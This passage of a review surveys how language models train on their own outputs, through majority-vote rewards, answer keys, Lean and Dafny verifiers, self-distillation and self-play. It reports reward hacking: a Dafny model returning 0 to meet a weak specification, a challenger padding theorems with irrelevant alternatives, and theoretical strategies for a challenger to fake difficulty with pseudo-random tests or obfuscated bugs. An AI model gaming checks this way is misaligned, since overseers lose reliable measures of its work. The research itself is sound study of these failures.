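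One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also finds that random rewards, and even rewards for matching a wrong majority answer, raised this model's score. The instruction-trained version gained little, and the paper suggests that the base model's initial score was too low because the prompt suited it poorly. Training may therefore have helped the base model recall known solutions, write answers in the expected form, or both.

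Another explanation is clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model. With random rewards, clipping may favour behaviour that was already common, such as Qwen's habit of solving problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It also argues that contamination did not affect its results, because none of its training sets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses overlap with the training problems, but the model could still have memorised MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a third view, that clipping has too little effect to matter and the strength of the original model is decisive, and treats the question as open.

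The prompts also affect the outcome of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour that the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

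Tests of intrinsic rewards therefore need a random reward for comparison. Zhao and colleagues included one and found that self-certainty gave stable improvements, while random rewards and entropy minimisation both led to collapse. In the TTRL experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's gains are more convincing evidence for majority voting than Qwen's larger gains. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 15.1 points, whereas random rewards have improved Llama models little on that benchmark and sometimes made them worse.

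## What changes when something outside the model checks the answers?

When something outside the model checks the answers, training stops rewarding the model's own mistakes, and accuracy rises further and more steadily than when the model judges its own answers. The gains still level off, often within a few rounds, because a check can reward only the right answers the model produces. A check can also be incomplete or wrong.

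### Sample, check, train

In the simplest version of the training loop, an outside check replaces the model's own judgment. The model trains only on the sampled solutions that pass, then writes new ones for the next round. STaR used an answer key as the check. When the model failed a problem, STaR also supplied the right answer and prompted the model for reasoning that led to it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop called ReST-EM. In both methods, each round retrains the original model on solutions written by the latest one.

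Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rounds with a long series of small updates, and it learns from failed answers as well as successful ones. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

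If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a proof checker instead of an answer key. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes how such provers learn from their own successes and failures, and how training on the successful proofs prepares them for harder problems.

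The proof checker Lean accepts only a complete proof, whereas checking against an answer key can pass a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number. Lean also needs only a formal statement of the theorem, not a known proof, so in principle a system can keep training on problems its designers couldn't solve themselves.

### The same training with right and wrong labels

GRPO works the same way whether the reward comes from an answer key or a majority vote, so researchers can change only the source of the reward. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* with three Qwen3 base models and Phi-4-mini, training each for two passes through DAPO with eight samples per problem. One version used the known answers, another used majority votes, and a third used majority votes but gave zero weight to problems where the vote disagreed with the known answer.

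With ordinary majority votes, accuracy rose at first and then fell quickly. The share of correct votes was already declining before that drop. With the wrong votes masked, accuracy stayed stable.

This suggests that wrong labels were the main cause of reward collapse, because the masked version still trained the model to agree with itself. If agreement itself were harmful, for example by reducing variety, the masked runs should have deteriorated too. Masking also removes the reward for giving the same answer to every problem, since that answer would almost always be wrong and almost every problem would have zero weight.

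The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wrong labels. Votes are mostly wrong on hard problems, so masking also leaves a smaller and easier training set, and Shafayat and colleagues found that easy problems delay collapse. But another of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that wrong labels are themselves harmful. When they supplied known answers for a fifth of the problems, models trained on those problems alone did better than models also trained on majority votes for the rest.

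Masking is a way to diagnose the problem and can't replace an answer key, since it requires knowing whether every vote is right. A more practical method, which Wang and colleagues call CARE, gets by with known answers for 20% of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | Known answers for 20% (CARE) | Known answers for all |
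| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Majority votes achieved 58% to 74% of the gain from known answers. Wang and colleagues aimed to compare each run at its best point, so these figures probably leave out the collapse that followed. The gap was much wider on logic puzzles of which Qwen3-1.7B initially solved less than 1%, since a vote helps little when the right answer is that rare. Majority votes raised its accuracy to 3.6%, and known answers raised it to 20.9%.

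CARE trains small classifiers to predict which votes are right and which wrong votes would mislead the model most. It uses the known answers for the most misleading votes, trains on the 10% to 25% of votes that look most reliable, and discards the rest. It measures how misleading a vote is by the distance between the eight samples' advantages under the voted answer and under the true answer. If four of the eight samples agree on a wrong answer, the distance is 5.0 when two of the other four are right and 2.8 when none are. A known answer is therefore most valuable on problems where the model occasionally finds the right answer but more of its samples agree on a wrong one.

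### Levelling off with known answers

A correct answer key can't help much with a problem the model almost never solves. If one sample in 1,000 is right, a group of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, used known answers as hints for problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They showed the model the answer, asked for the reasoning, and kept that reasoning if the model could use it to reach the right answer. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model first saw nearly all of this reasoning and had to finish it. The researchers then removed one step at a time from the end, until the model had to solve the problem from the question alone.

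They repeated the whole procedure three times with models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. These are average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

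No model improved in the third round. The exact stopping point is uncertain because two of the six problem sets are small, with 30 and 40 problems. Five more correct answers on those two sets account for over 70% of the first model's gain. The first model's scores hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH, the two largest sets.

Liu and colleagues trace the plateau to problems that a model cannot explain even when given the answer. In one, Jeanette can juggle three objects and learns to juggle two more each week, so after five weeks she can juggle 13. Qwen2.5-7B counted only four weeks of progress, got 11, and wrote that the supplied answer was wrong. In another attempt, it again got 11 but gave 13 as its final answer. Reasoning like this provides no useful training data for the next round.

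Sometimes the model was right and the external answer key was wrong. In one GSM8K problem about what Henry spent on pills over 14 days, the key gives $41, the cost for a single day, instead of the correct total of $574. Liu and colleagues found more than 30 such errors, about 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved.

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found a similar plateau with simpler methods. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on human-written answers in the first round. In later rounds, each model wrote 50 answers to every problem. It then trained on the correct answers, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternated between the two. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Gains varied a lot. With training on correct answers alone, Llama 2 improved by 12.3 points on GSM8K but only 2.4 on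 a set of programming problems.

A closer look at Mistral 7B showed that its answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations under every version of the training. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers. Training on GSM8K also changed the model's accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, which it had not trained on. Accuracy on these problems fell when the model trained on correct answers alone. It rose when the model trained on pairs, but mainly on the easier problems, so the gap between the easiest and hardest problems grew.

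A model can level off while its reward is still informative. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 paper on scarce data, noisy rewards and self-generated rewards, finds that training reward climbs steadily for a long period in models that generalise to new problems. Models that don't generalise reach a high training reward quickly and gain little from further training.

### New ability or better odds?

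Wu and colleagues also tested whether the later models could solve problems that the first-round model could not. They took the test problems that a later model had solved and the first-round model had missed, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. Random guessing would do the same on multiple-choice questions, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving right answers more often, not from solving problems that the first-round model was unable to solve.

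Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a wider dispute with the same kind of test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the findings, training often raised pass@1, but with many samples per problem it failed to extend the range of problems the model could solve, and sometimes narrowed it. Two invented problems show how both can happen at once:

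| | Original model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem A, chance of success per sample | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B, chance of success per sample | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Training has made the model ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has also eliminated the rare solution to problem B. If this is what usually happens, training with an answer key is also a form of sharpening, except that it moves probability towards correct answers rather than towards whichever answers the model already gives most often.

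Later evidence supports part of this view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which starting a reply with a short cue from the training data, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. One word carries almost no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the ability before reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have found that training does extend what a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) reports that models trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many samples it drew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training makes the model better at simple sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, and these improved skills combine into solutions the original model would never have written.

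Making each step more reliable can greatly improve a model's success rate on long problems. If a problem takes 20 independent steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will solve the whole problem less than once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 12% of the time. In practice, the trained model has a new ability, even though the original model could already do each step some of the time.

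The disagreement is therefore partly about what "new" means. Every possible text has some probability, however small, so no solution is outside a model's range, and "new" can only mean "not found within a given number of samples". It is more useful to ask which problems a model can solve with a practical number of samples, and that depends on whether a verifier is available when the model is in use. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, an open theorem prover, drew up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. A success rate of one in 10,000 is useful if Lean can pick out a valid proof, but almost useless if nothing checks the answers. In that case, raising the rate to 60% is a large improvement.

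A model trained on known answers cannot learn from problems where none of its samples succeed. Both sides accept this, which is why the replies rely on longer training, sub-tasks, or a curriculum that leads up to the hard problems.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier checks exactly what its designers wrote down, which may be less than they meant. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. Verified programs received the highest reward, and programs that compiled but failed verification received partial credit. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

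Much of this success came from flaws in the specifications. One task was to find the smallest box for packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result be zero or more. The model wrote a program that returned 0, and Dafny correctly verified it. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a function that calculated the area, so the model just called that function.

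Tan found these patterns by inspecting the five problems with full logged outputs, so nobody knows how common they were across the whole set. He then took a broader collection of 2,334 tasks and used a language model to remove those with weak or revealing specifications, which left 1,149. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. These tasks were also harder than the original ones and used a different output format, so comparing the two runs doesn't measure how much of the original success was cheating.

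Better tasks and more feedback produced progress. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, could read Dafny's error messages and try each task up to four times. Training raised the share of filtered tasks for which it found a verified solution from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Proofs of theorems have the same weak point, since Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Writing good statements is slow. Tan reports that in one large formalisation project, a team of expert mathematicians took a month to translate the statement of a single key theorem.

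Answer keys leave even more unchecked, because they cover only the final answer and not the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, a model trained to answer without any reasoning improved about as much as one trained to reason first. Rewarding correct answers can therefore raise accuracy even when the written reasoning has little effect on the answer.

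### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation is a borderline case between outside checking and self-judgment. Two copies of one model take part. The student answers the question as usual. The teacher sees the same question plus extra information, such as a reference solution or the error messages from running the student's program. The teacher doesn't write its own answer. Instead, it reads the student's answer token by token and gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and the student trains to match them. In one common version, the student minimises

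loss = average over tokens of KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

This loss guides the student at every word, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole answer. The teacher uses the student's own weights, but the information that makes it better than the student usually comes from outside the model.

He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, found that the extra information given to the teacher largely determines the result. They trained Qwen3-8B for 50 updates on LiveCodeBench with six different teacher contexts, among them execution feedback, a successful solution from another sample, and no extra information. Before training, they measured how much each context raised the teacher's accuracy above the student's. The student's eventual gain was about 1.5 times that difference,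 and close to zero when there was no difference. The relationship was almost perfectly linear, though it rests on only six data points. For an OLMo model, the multiplier was only about 0.7.

It is doubtful that such gains carry over to new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, examined SDPO, a method that gives the teacher execution feedback and a successful solution if one of the student's samples has passed. Its original evaluation on LiveCodeBench used the same problems for training and testing, with some of the test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two separate halves and trained for 200 updates. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

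| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

GRPO used the test results only as a reward and improved modestly on new problems. SDPO used much richer information, but it mostly learned the training problems and produced fewer distinct solutions. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one field of science, SDPO lowered the model's average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

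Reference solutions also contribute little. In a method called OPSD, the teacher sees a worked solution to each mathematics problem. Adhinarta and colleagues tried replacing it with the solution to a different problem, or removing it. They tested Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode turned off. Average accuracy on three competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with the correct solution, 33.2% with an unrelated one, and 44.6% with none.

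The gain depended on the teacher having its thinking mode switched on. When it was off, accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% whatever information the teacher was given. The model could already reason at length, and the student learned to do so in a mode where it normally doesn't. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, also found that removing the solution changed little when teacher and student used different modes. When both used thinking mode, accuracy generally declined over 300 updates in two models.

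If the reference solution adds so little, a model might manage without one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, replaced it with the model's own majority answer. Their method, U-OPSD, samples eight solutions and skips the problem unless at least half of them agree. The teacher then sees one of the agreeing solutions in full, and the student trains on its own disagreeing attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

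| Model | Before training | Majority vote as reward | GRPO with known answers | OPSD with reference solutions | U-OPSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 41.0 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 43.6 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 76.1 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

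The version with no outside information matched or beat the versions that had it. In a sample of 64 training problems, 13.3% of the majority answers the method used were wrong, but these errors apparently did little harm. However, training lasted only 150 updates, too few to show whether such errors would build up. The researchers also report the best of several checkpoints and did not repeat the runs.

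The results for ordinary OPSD are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that, with thinking switched off in both teacher and student, reference solutions raised Qwen3-8B's average from 21.5% to 29.4% on the three competitions that Adhinarta and colleagues used. Adhinarta and colleagues, also with thinking off in both, found a rise of only 19.3% to 19.5%. Until someone explains this difference, it is unclear how far the larger gains from U-OPSD would carry over to other experiments.

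The content of the majority solution seems to matter. When the teacher saw only the final answer, Qwen3-8B was less accurate after training than before. The full solution might help because its argument is usually correct, or because any long, careful solution leads the teacher to reason more carefully. Giving the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem, as Adhinarta and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

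## Can a model also invent its own training problems?

A model can invent its own training problems, and training on them usually improves it for a few rounds before the gains level off or partly reverse. Wrong answers are one cause, but progress can stall even when a program checks every answer, because the invented problems may become harder without becoming more useful.

A fixed collection of problems becomes less useful as a model trains, because the model stops learning from problems that it always or never solves. In self-play, a challenger writes new problems and a solver answers them. Both usually start from the same model, and both keep training, so the problems can become harder as the solver improves.

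### Rewards for middling difficulty

The solver learns from the contrast between its right and wrong answers. If it solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The challenger's reward therefore depends on how often the solver succeeds.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, sample ten answers to each invented question and give the challenger

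reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

where p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. A question on which five answers agree earns 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that are right, except that a problem earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. This seems to favour problems that are almost impossible. But in a small batch of attempts, the solver often fails such a problem every time, and then the challenger gets no reward. With eight attempts, the expected reward is

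1 − p − (1 − p)^8

where the last term is the chance that all eight fail. The expected reward peaks at 0.65 when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. It is only 0.29 when the solver succeeds 5% of the time, and 0.25 when it succeeds 75% of the time.

### Answers from votes and answers from code

R-Zero has no outside check. In each round, the challenger trains against a frozen copy of the solver and then writes 8,000 math questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

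Because p̂ measures whether the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct, a badly posed question can earn the same reward as a hard one. A question that leaves out a necessary fact will also split the solver's answers. Huang and colleagues use the filter partly to remove such questions. Without it, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. They also reduce the reward for questions that resemble many others in the same batch. Removing this penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%.

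In Absolute Zero, a single model both proposes and solves problems about Python programs. To propose a problem, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The software runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. To solve a problem, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks each answer, so the model gets no reward for a wrong answer, even one it gives often.

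The loop started from one trivial program that returned its input. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6% to 61.6% on code and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although the model never trained on a mathematics benchmark. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion.

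Some of the improvement in mathematics probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, as in other experiments with Qwen models. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 20.2%, which was lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction training, already scored 37.0%.

Absolute Zero's code execution is a more reliable check than R-Zero's votes, but it didn't produce better results in mathematics. Huang and colleagues ran both methods on four models, and R-Zero had the higher mathematics average on all four, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. R-Zero practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised programming, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two checks. It does show that the subject of the invented problems can matter as much as the quality of the check, at least over a few rounds.

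### What longer runs show

Huang and colleagues continued R-Zero for four rounds with three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics, in per cent:

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

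Most of the gain came in the first round. The gain depended on training the challenger, since the *R-Zero* project page reports that the 4-billion-parameter solver scored only 44.4% when an untrained challenger wrote the questions. All three models eventually lost some of their gains but stayed well above where they started. The largest model declined last, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

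The labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The filter required the same range of agreement in every round, so agreement had become a weaker sign of correctness. GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes on the harder questions, which would exaggerate the decline.

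Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, found a similar decline with answers that people had verified. They ran seven rounds with Qwen3-8B-Base. When the challenger explored freely, the solver's average accuracy in mathematics rose from 63.4% to 69.5% in round three, then fell to 68.0% by round seven. In a version with a looser filter, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five. Training on those answers reinforces the solver's mistakes, as it does when people write the problems.

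The proposed remedy, DiagEvo, uses the solver's failures to decide what it should practise. A separate, frozen model compares a solution that reached the majority answer with one that didn't, and records where the reasoning diverged. In one case, the solver had to find x from log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two values, but only one is greater than 5, as the second logarithm requires. Only one of the compared solutions included this check. The challenger then wrote new questions that required the same kind of check, alongside questions on freely chosen topics.

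DiagEvo also drops questions on which the vote is close. The most common answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a six-to-three split passes but a five-to-four split does not.

With these changes, accuracy peaked higher and two rounds later, at 72.3% in round five, then fell to 71.4% by round seven. The majority answers used as labels were right for 75% of the round-five questions instead of 65%. DiagEvo treats a weakness as mastered when the solver's answers agree often enough, so it can count a consistent mistake as mastery. The researchers also used 600 questions with known answers to choose the best round, so knowing when to stop still required outside information.

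### A perfect checker is not enough

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, avoided wrong labels by using theorems in Lean as problems, so that a proof checker graded every answer. They ran self-play for about 200 rounds on 3,323 problems, much longer than earlier researchers had. The solver and the challenger, which they call the conjecturer, both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

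The goal was to prove as many of the 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the challenger wrote a related but simpler one as a stepping stone. The solver attempted every original and invented theorem eight times and trained on its successful proofs, except for theorems it already proved more than half the time. The challenger's reward was zero if the solver never proved the theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30%, and 1 − s otherwise, as in Absolute Zero.

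With only this reward, the challenger drifted towards needless complexity. After about four million attempts by the solver, it wrote more and more theorems whose conclusions had the form "A or B or C". These eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A proof has to establish only one of the alternatives, so including irrelevant ones may be an easy way to adjust the difficulty without adding useful mathematics.

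To fix this, a third copy of the model, called the guide, scored each invented theorem. It gave up to five points for relevance to the unproved theorem, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions. A very complex conclusion reduced the whole score to zero. The challenger's reward became (1 − s) times this score, so even a theorem of ideal difficulty earned less than the full reward if it was irrelevant or had a complex conclusion. With the guide, the invented theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the original ones.

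Bailey and colleagues compared the methods by fitting a curve to the share of the original theorems that the solver had proved at least once after C attempts:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial share, C_mid is the midpoint of the curve and B controls its steepness. A, the share that the solver would approach with unlimited attempts, was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The guide's long-term benefit is therefore small, and it is somewhat uncertain because A typically varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run.

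Basing the invented theorems on unproved ones mattered more than the guide. When the challenger invented theorems on any topic and had no guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. Freezing the challenger prevented it from drifting, but the solver soon learned to prove every theorem the challenger could produce. The frozen version did worse than the one that drifted, but still beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

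The solver can also stop the loop. When trained with a method similar to GRPO, the solver became almost deterministic and proved each theorem either every time or never, so the challenger had no reward to learn from. Self-play with this solver did about as well as the same training without invented problems.

The full method eventually proved more of the 3,323 theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times as large, did with four attempts at each theorem. Lean verified every proof, so the achievement is real, but the smaller model had many more attempts. It made about 1,600 per theorem over 200 rounds while training on its successes, and a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded.

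A more informative result is that self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it took eight million attempts to reinforcement learning's four million. Part of this advantage comes from the extra attempts and from choosing theorems on which the other method had failed, but self-play made steady progress on these theorems from the start of the run.

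The guide's standard for a good theorem also came partly from people. After a long test run, Bailey and colleagues found flaws in the invented theorems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions explicitly penalised conclusions with many unrelated alternatives, and the guide applied this standard thousands of times without help.

### A challenger that wins without teaching

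Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that a sufficiently capable challenger can earn its full reward while the solver learns nothing useful. In their system, one model plays both roles. As challenger it inserts bugs into real software, and as solver it learns to repair them, with tests to check whether each repair worked. The challenger's reward for a valid bug is a rescaled version of the one in Absolute Zero, and with eight attempts it is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, whatever the reason for the failures.

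The crudest way to reach that rate is to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. Banning random tests doesn't prevent this, because a test can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the submitted code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different repairs still pass or fail by chance. If the challenger can't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it, leaving the solver no way to improve its chances.

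A challenger with fewer options can still confine training to a narrow range of problems. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the challenger can set only multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves. It can also chain ordinary problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. A solver that gets each problem right 80% of the time will complete a chain of six 26% of the time. When it improves to 90%, a chain of 13 lowers its success rate to 25%. The challenger keeps nearly its maximum reward while the solver practises one kind of task indefinitely.

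This argument is theoretical, and Wei, Sun and colleagues don't report seeing such strategies in full. They note that even a superintelligent challenger might not find them without information about how its training worked. But the strategies can arise without planning, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. The theorems with many alternatives in Bailey and colleagues' experiment look like a mild case of the same problem.

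### Why chess and Go are different

The hope for self-play comes in large part from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and reached superhuman strength at all three by playing against itself. In these games, the rules determine which positions can arise and who has won, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

That last property keeps the problems useful. A chess player who relies on one opening trap starts losing once the opponent learns to avoid it, and must play better to make the game hard again. A challenger that relies on long multiplication can keep using it as the solver improves, because it can add another digit. More generally, a challenger can make a problem harder by making it longer or more obscure.

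Playing against a copy of itself also keeps the difficulty about right for a model without a separate reward, since the opponent is equally strong. Mathematics and programming have no built-in opponent. Lean determines whether a proof is valid, but not which theorems are worth proving.

More self-play should therefore help in chess and Go, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Wei, Sun and colleagues, however, recommend stopping self-play between a challenger and a solver before the challenger finds its best strategy. They also recommend keeping the challenger close to its original instructions and basing its problems on large, varied collections of real material.

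### Problems based on real material

Real material also supplies knowledge that self-play can't create. Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language but would not discover most of what programmers have built with it. The same applies to Absolute Zero, which can learn only from what the model already knows and what Python's rules imply.

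Two models that train only with each other may develop a way of communicating that works for them but not for people. Self-play can also produce strategies that don't fit how people behave. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The theoretically optimal response is to accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

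Several methods have added outside material to the basic loop. *SPICE* has the challenger write questions from a large collection of documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which shows the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on problems of middling difficulty from both human and invented sets. Wei, Ding and colleagues compare these methods by average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, in per cent:

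| Method | Outside help | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | – | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| R-Zero | None | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few | Human-written examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| DiagEvo | Separate model to diagnose errors | 53.5 | 57.4 |

Using documents raised the smaller model's score by 2.3 points over R-Zero but made almost no difference to the larger model. Human-written examples helped both. DiagEvo scored highest and used neither, so the problems can be improved without outside material, at least in short runs. Some of these scores come from an earlier paper, so small differences may not mean much.

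In the software experiment, Wei, Sun and colleagues gave Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, a collection of real programs without descriptions of known bugs. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of a version trained on the same programs with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

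Using real programs didn't guarantee useful problems. When the researchers just asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver improved least. The solver improved more when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when the model also sometimes undid past changes recorded in a program's history. Those changes were examples of how real software develops. The solver's failed repairs also became new bugs, which added the kinds of mistakes programmers naturally make.

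The reward for middling difficulty, by contrast, hardly mattered, since rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well. Wei, Sun and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the challenger what makes a bug suitable. Their runs lasted only 150 updates, so they don't show whether real programs would keep a challenger from drifting in a run as long as Bailey and colleagues'.

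## Can a model be trained into a dependable judge of its own work?

Training can make a model a much better judge of its own work, but it has not yet made one dependable. The strongest judges learned what counts as correct from outside the model, through experts' scores, reference solutions or a reward model trained on other data. A model's own verdicts can be enough to train it when the check is very simple, but on other tasks the model can drift towards approving everything.

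### Verdicts on arithmetic puzzles

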